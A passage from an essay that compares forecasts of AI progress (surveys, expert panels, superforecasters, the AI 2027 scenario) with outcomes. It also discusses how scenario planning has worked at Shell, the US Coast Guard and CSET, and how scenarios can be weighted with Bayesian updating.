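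Cotra based her rate mainly on research into how far the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had fallen over time. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced models left far more room for improvement. Her forecast required her to choose several past series to extend, and she had said she was least sure about algorithms. One critic warned that her answer depended on one or two rough guesses, though he worried most about the price of chips, which she got about right.

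### The Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects and others were superforecasters. The institute rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

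The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI. The table shows the figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
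|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If we treat the olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 1.91 and the specialists' is 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible. The specialists thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely.

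The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In all six cases the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Their optimism made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so their better results on AI may come from enthusiasm for their own field as much as from knowledge of it. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

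Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to forecasters' views on the risk of human extinction, so it doesn't help decide which of those views to trust.

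Extrapolation also worked for AI models' skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the Brier scores of AI models and superforecasters. Starting from a model run in October 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and the models' improvement over the previous year at 0.015. At that rate the models would draw level in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. They had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute planned a new round for the autumn.

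### One year ahead

Late in 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast eleven results for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had heard about the survey on social media or in the site's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

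| Subject | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
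| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so some respondents were forecasting a much smaller rise than the table suggests. The Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

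Roughly half of the error in the revenue forecast came from the starting figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The four remaining questions were whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. It raised three of them, for cybersecurity, the ability to act autonomously, and help with biological and similar weapons. The median forecasts had put the chances of these increases at 60%, 65% and 30%. Their average Brier score is 0.52, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored.

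People who expected very powerful machines by 2030 forecast higher FrontierMath scores than the others, but they were no more accurate overall. A forecaster can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are weak evidence that AI can do useful work. Cotra, who came third, had expected forecasters to overrate AI's practical value, but she reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her own guesses were too high on most of the tests and too low on revenue.

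### The expert panel and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include leading AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

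The panel was even further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no earlier model had solved.

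Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sat on the panel. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

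Most forecasters expected the best AI systems to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the systems did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now.

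Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it scored 40% at the end of 2025. He gives two reasons. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when their growth was closer to exponential. A score of 10% that doubles every four months reaches 80% after a year, but someone who saw the first doubling and expected ten more points every four months would predict 40%.

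In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts for the end of the year. Her medians were a 24-hour time horizon at 50% reliability, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and $110 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By early March she thought her time-horizon forecast was clearly too low. METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November reported a record score of 174 on the index.

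She had also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. In August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. She counted this as meeting, in spirit, her 20% forecast of a publishable paper, though people doubted that the agents could write the paper well. But no AI had organised a wedding for a hundred guests, and she couldn't tell whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

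One of the panel's best-known results rested on a confusing question. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. An answer of 25% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, or from someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to disagree. After readers objected, the institute revised its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

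### A famous maths problem, 28 years early

In December 2024, researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people had solved only one. The researchers' median answer was about 2054. An AI system solved one of the problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026.

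The survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so a few odd answers can't explain the error. Other forecasters came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. The median member of the expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

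Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI solved the problem about 20 months after he spoke.

Earlier surveys of AI researchers had shown signs that their dates were unreliable. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When forecasters already use everything they know, new information should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so a jump of this size suggests that researchers in 2022 gave too little weight to evidence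 they already had.

The wording of the question affected forecasts even more. In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines would be able to do every occupation was more than 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* describes this sensitivity to wording as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys, and adds that people optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is right that such a bias is possible, but the surveyed researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics.

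### Stories and numbers side by side

The next table sets *AI 2027* beside numerical forecasts of similar quantities. Revenue means one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

| Quantity | Forecast | Made | Looking ahead | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About 4 months | 85% | 74.5% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | AI Digest survey | December 2024 | 12 months | 88% | 80.9% |
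| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 17 months | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Revenue of three AI companies | AI Digest survey | December 2024 | 12 months | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of three AI companies | Cotra | January 2026 | 12 months | $110 billion | Two of them passed $100 billion in July |
| Time horizon, 50% reliability | *AI 2027*'s published curve | April 2025 | 10 months | Growth along the curve | 0.66 times that pace |
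| Time horizon, 50% reliability | Cotra | January 2026 | 12 months | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks |
| Jobs | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 20 months | Turmoil for junior programmers in late 2026 | Beginners made up 7% of big technology firms' hires in late 2025, against 15% in 2023 |
| Jobs and growth | Most forecasters, according to Todd | 2025 | About a year | No large effect | No large effect by October 2026 |

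Both coding forecasts were too high, and the survey's was closer even though it was made three times as far in advance. Both revenue forecasts were too low by similar factors, 1.7 for the story and 1.9 for the survey. The job forecasts are compatible, since beginners can struggle to find work, as in the story, while total employment barely moves. None of the broad numbers would show the beginners' difficulty.

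The resemblance on coding and revenue isn't surprising, because *AI 2027* was partly a numerical forecast. It extended trends in computing power, revenue and time horizons, then built a plot around them. The survey's questions also covered what mattered most in that plot, and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of the survey's results. People in this circle read the same charts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Both the story and the survey overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

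The respondents were also self-selected, as are people who write scenarios. People who follow a newsletter about AI tend to expect rapid progress, which made them look better in a period when progress was rapid. In a slow period they would have looked worse than the superforecasters, who were the more cautious group in every survey here.

For revenue, as for dates, a median forecast can differ from a scenario that follows a single path, even when both express the same beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's revenue has a 35% chance of being $30 billion, a 10% chance of $40 billion, a 30% chance of $60 billion and a 25% chance of $120 billion. The median is $60 billion, but a scenario that follows the most likely outcome would use $30 billion. If revenue turns out to be $60 billion, the median will look exactly right, while the scenario's figure will be half the actual revenue.

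A long run of misses is also weaker evidence than it appears. If medians are well calibrated, results should beat them half the time, and ten independent results would all do so only about once in a thousand times. But test scores, revenue and time horizons all rose faster when AI progress sped up, so ten misses may be little more evidence than one. This limits how harshly we can judge the panel and how much credit *AI 2027* deserves for getting several related quantities roughly right.

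Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the most successful of the period, isn't in the table because it contains few numbers that anyone else forecast. No scoring rule can put its claims on the same scale as the probabilities that the tournament's participants gave a year later. In a fair test, the same people would write a story and give probabilities for the quantities in it on the same day.

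## Scenarios joined to probabilities, and their effect on decisions

Comparing a story with a survey shows only which was more accurate, but scenario planners usually defend their method by saying it leads to better decisions. They most often cite Shell, whose planners described an oil crisis before the real one began in October 1973.

### Shell and the oil shock

War broke out that month between Israel and its neighbours. Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to some of Israel's supporters. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to more than $11. In its own history of the scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that its managers were ready because they had already imagined such a crisis.

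To judge the producing countries' interests, the planners had compared each country's reserves with its ability to spend oil money. Wack reports that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. The planners therefore expected producers to limit output and raise prices around 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation.

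How much credit Shell's planners deserve depends on what caused the oil shock, which historians and economists dispute. Nuno Luis Madureira sets out the rival explanations in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, a collection edited by Bösch and Graf (2014). Some historians stress the war aims of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, some economists think demand had already outgrown supply at the old prices, and others point to governments taking control of their oil and wanting to conserve it. Shell's planners had found the cause if the market or conservation drove the price rise, but they were partly lucky if the war did.

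They also underestimated the price. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack, reports that the planners warned in 1972 and early 1973 that the price could rise to as much as $10. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, quotes the scenario books, in which the highest price as of January 1973 was still $6.15. The planners may have mentioned higher figures in conversation. Even $6.15 was bold, since official experts at the time expected $3 to $4.50 in 1985, according to Madureira.

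Shell's scenarios had a mixed effect on its decisions, and most of its decision centres did not act on the 1972 set. Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, thinks the scenarios mainly restrained managers who wanted to invest too much. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refiners out of expanding. But the planners had expected expensive oil to favour nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a reactor business. It gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

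Jefferson also recalls that when he guessed in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. The Shah fell in 1979. A memoir is more likely to include guesses that came true, but the episode suggests that even a team famous for imagining the unexpected could dismiss a surprising outcome.

Shell's planners used a technique that would help anyone who can't estimate odds. In 1973 they wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The postal company could work out in the same way what its reserved land would cost if cheap drones arrived in 2035 instead of 2030.

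Shell's later ventures in Russia are the best-documented case of scenarios helping a company even though they missed some major events. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) draws on interviews and archives covering 1994 to 2016. Shell's scenarios included the growing importance of gas and a Russian government that wanted more control, and Vecchiato argues that managers who had considered these possibilities reacted faster than their rivals. From 2009 Shell was the first foreign company to produce and export Russian gas, though it had already ceded control of the project to the state company Gazprom under government pressure. The study ends too early to cover the full outcome, since Shell left in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

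### Companies that plan and companies that prosper

Nobody can know what Shell would have done without scenarios, so some researchers have compared many companies. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, measured companies' preparation in 2008 and their results in 2015. They judged how much foresight each company needed and compared that with how developed its practices were. They called companies that did enough "vigilant" and those that did more than they needed "neurotic".

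According to slides by Rohrbeck (2018), vigilant companies had a profitability of 16%, against 12% for all companies, and their market value had grown by 75%, against 25%. Press summaries describe this 50-percentage-point gap in growth as "200 per cent higher", which makes it sound larger than it is.

According to Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, the sample was only 70 large European companies, of which about one in five prepared well. That makes roughly 14 vigilant companies, so a single one could substantially change their average growth. If 13 had grown by 50% and one had become five times as valuable, the average would also be 75%.

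The study measured preparation in 2008 and success in 2015, so the success can't have paid for the planning. But good management could explain both, since well-run companies could afford foresight departments in 2008 and may still have been well run in 2015. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar profits and growth before 2008. Foresight also covers more than scenarios, so the study can't show which practices helped.

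The "neurotic" companies, which planned beyond their needs, did surprisingly poorly, according to EDHEC, a French business school. This counts slightly against the idea that rich companies just plan more, because if that were the only explanation, these companies should have done well.

The evidence from inside organisations is thinner. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, a study without random assignment, found no significant effect of scenario planning on participants' perceptions of their organisation's agility.

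### The Coast Guard's scenarios

The United States Coast Guard has used long-range scenarios for longer than most public bodies. It began in 1998 with an exercise called Long View, which it renamed Evergreen in 2003 and has repeated since. In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, the foresight researcher J. Peter Scoblic studied the programme, then 23 years old, to learn how such an effort becomes established and influences strategy. He ends the report by proposing foresight across the whole government.

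The U.S. Coast Guard credits Evergreen with making "maritime domain awareness" central to its strategy. The phrase means knowing which ships, cargoes and people are at sea and what threat they might pose. But security agencies would probably have wanted this after the September 2001 attacks anyway.

In 2020, RAND researchers found that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning had few obvious links to its foresight work. CNAS (2022), a defence think tank, cites this finding against the programme. Scoblic's more favourable view could still be right if the exercises changed how officers think without visibly affecting planning documents. To test that, the Coast Guard could compare the decisions of officers who took part with those of similar officers who did not.

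The programme was still running in August 2025, when *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) described new reports on space, Antarctica and the seabed. The programme's survival shows that successive commanders have valued it, but that is weaker evidence that it works than better decisions would be.

### From stories to weights

Kleiner describes a failure that probabilities might have prevented. During the dot-com bubble, he helped an internet service provider write four scenarios. Three described easy success, and in the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. He couldn't get his clients to take Gruel seriously, and the company no longer exists. Because nobody had to state how likely Gruel was, the clients could ignore it without defending that choice.

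Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A better crystal ball*, proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners write contrasting scenarios, look for early events that would be more likely in one scenario than in another, and ask forecasters to estimate the probability of those events. As forecasts change and events happen, the planners adjust how much weight they give each scenario.

Suppose a government must decide in January 2027 whether to set up a unit to test advanced AI. Its planners write three scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress accelerates (30% probability), stays steady (50%) or slows down (20%). As an early event to watch for, they choose a rise of at least ten points in the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of June. "More people will use chatbots" would be a poor choice because it is likely in all three scenarios.

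Bayes' rule gives the new weight of a scenario S after an event E:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

Here P(S) is the scenario's old weight, P(E | S) is the chance of the event if the scenario is true, and P(E) is the overall chance of the event. With the invented figures in the table, P(E) is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.40. The new weight for acceleration is therefore 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%.

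| Scenario | Weight in January | Chance of a ten-point rise | Weight if it happens | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30% | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| Slowdown | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 31.7% |

The government can revise its probabilities before June by asking forecasters how likely the rise is. The planners' figures imply a 40% chance. If good forecasters put it at 60%, the planners can average the last two columns, giving 60% of the weight to the first and 40% to the second, which raises the probability of acceleration from 30% to 40%. However, the forecasters may disagree for a reason other than expecting acceleration, such as thinking that the index could rise quickly even in the steady scenario, so the planners should ask them why before changing the weights.

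The weights matter only if they could change the decision. Say the testing unit costs £100 million and would prevent £300 million of damage under acceleration, £50 million under steady progress and none in a slowdown. In January the expected benefit is £115 million, so building the unit then has an expected gain of £15 million. If the government waits until June and builds only if the index has risen, the expected gain is £39.5 million. Waiting is therefore better if the delay does less than £24.5 million of harm.

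Choosing the right events is the hard part. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI. They collected 75 questions and estimated how much they could expect each answer to shift a forecast of human extinction by 2100. *AI 2027*'s pace multiplier is a cruder indicator because it can't show which alternative scenario is becoming more likely.

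A scenario that nobody wrote starts with a weight of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Planners should therefore reserve some weight for "none of these". Events that share a cause also provide less evidence together than independent events would. If the same new model raises both the index and a company's revenue, treating these as separate evidence will overstate the case for acceleration.

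Scenarios can also distort probability estimates, as they did in Tetlock's exercise on Canada. It would be safer to get the estimates from separate forecasters who haven't worked through the scenarios, preferably ones with probability training, which helped more than scenario training in the forecasting tournament.

### The Georgetown trial

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, presents three scenarios for 2025 about technology and relations between the United States and China. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) summarises them as a tense balance between the two countries, an easing of tensions while a global AI industry grows, and a breakdown of globalisation in which AI becomes more national. The researchers broke the scenarios into short-term questions, which they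 put to volunteers on Foretell, a forecasting website.

Many of the questions concerned measures with a known history. For these, the researchers extended the past trend and tested whether the crowd could predict departures from it. If the trend pointed to 100, the crowd forecast 120 and the result was 115, the crowd had correctly predicted a departure. Departures are more informative than levels because most trends would continue in any of the scenarios.

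CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd's forecasts were better than the projections on the first 16 questions to close. The centre advised caution because the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open during the forecast period, so forecasters could already have seen some of the data.

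In a second trial, CSET asked about the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Its staff interviewed people involved, divided the subject into questions with definite answers, and collected forecasts from both the interviewees and the crowd. In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme for the American government.

These trials tested the forecasts, but not whether they helped anyone make a better decision or give more weight to the right scenario. Events since 2020 show how the weights could have gone wrong. By 2025 the United States was limiting chip exports to China and both countries had raised tariffs, while AI companies were growing quickly and selling around the world. Fast growth was part of the peaceful scenario, so a forecasting question about AI investment would have pointed towards an easing of tensions that didn't occur.

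### Asking a language model for a story

Planners could also use language models as forecasters, since the best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters. It is less clear whether a model should tell a story first. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT about events of 2022, although most of the models' training data ended in September 2021. They asked some questions directly, and for others they had the model write a scene set later, in which characters talk about what has happened to them. Over 100 trials, the stories made GPT-4's predictions significantly more accurate.

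The stories may have helped by getting around ChatGPT's tendency to decline to make predictions, in which case they drew out forecasts the model could already make. Running the same story many times also produces a spread of answers, which a single published scenario doesn't.

More basically, the model may already have had the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after September 2021. When Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment in 2024, after the training data had been extended to cover 2022, the model was much more accurate. This suggests that it was not simply recalling the answers the first time, though a few leaked facts could still have helped.

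There is also a reason to expect story prompts to fail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model trained only on past text may treat any text about the future as fiction. GPT-3.5, an older model, seemed to write as if in the present even when told not to. Fiction favours dramatic events, so a model imitating it would overstate their probability.

Settling both questions requires asking models about events that haven't happened yet, as *ForecastBench* does, so that no training data can contain the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test of story prompts.

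### When a scenario changes events

A published scenario can also affect the events it describes. Shell's planners tried to influence events by warning the governments of oil-importing countries, but Wack concluded that governments would act only after a crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, argues that the company also used scenarios to persuade officials and the public that oil companies should keep a leading role. In South Africa, Clem Sunter's 1987 book contrasted a "high road" to a multiracial society with a "low road" on which whites fought to keep apartheid. It became a bestseller, and Kleiner writes that people credit it with helping white South Africans accept a peaceful transition, though sanctions and negotiations also pushed them toward it.

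In May 2025, within two months of the publication of *AI 2027*, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. There is no public evidence that the scenario changed a decision.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* sees Vance's interest as a bad sign. It argues that readers mostly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, whatever its authors intended, and that this encourages the race the scenario describes. But American officials had been worrying about Chinese technology for years before the scenario appeared, so it can at most have strengthened their concern.

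A simple game shows how a story could encourage or discourage an AI race. Suppose a government scores the outcomes as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival races is p, holding back is worth 4 − 4p on average and racing is worth 3 − p. Holding back is better only if p is below one third. A vivid story that raises the government's estimate from 25% to 45% would therefore lead it to race. But if the story also convinces the government that a race between the two would end in disaster, and the 2 becomes −1, racing is worth 3 − 4p, which is always less than holding back. (This assumes that one country racing alone is less dangerous than two.)

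The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 to warn readers of disaster. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safe and the United States still comes out ahead, so a reader could conclude that the country needs a large lead before it can slow down for safety.

The project's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario a "best guess", and the authors say they don't endorse many of the actions in either ending. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Kokotajlo defended the format by saying too few people were thinking about superintelligence through concrete stories. These replies explain why the authors wrote the scenario but don't answer the objection about its effects.

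Their follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how governments could delay superintelligence, giving officials who worry about a race another course of events to consider. Kokotajlo, who discussed it in a later Lawfare episode, had already changed his estimate of how likely officials were to follow the plan.
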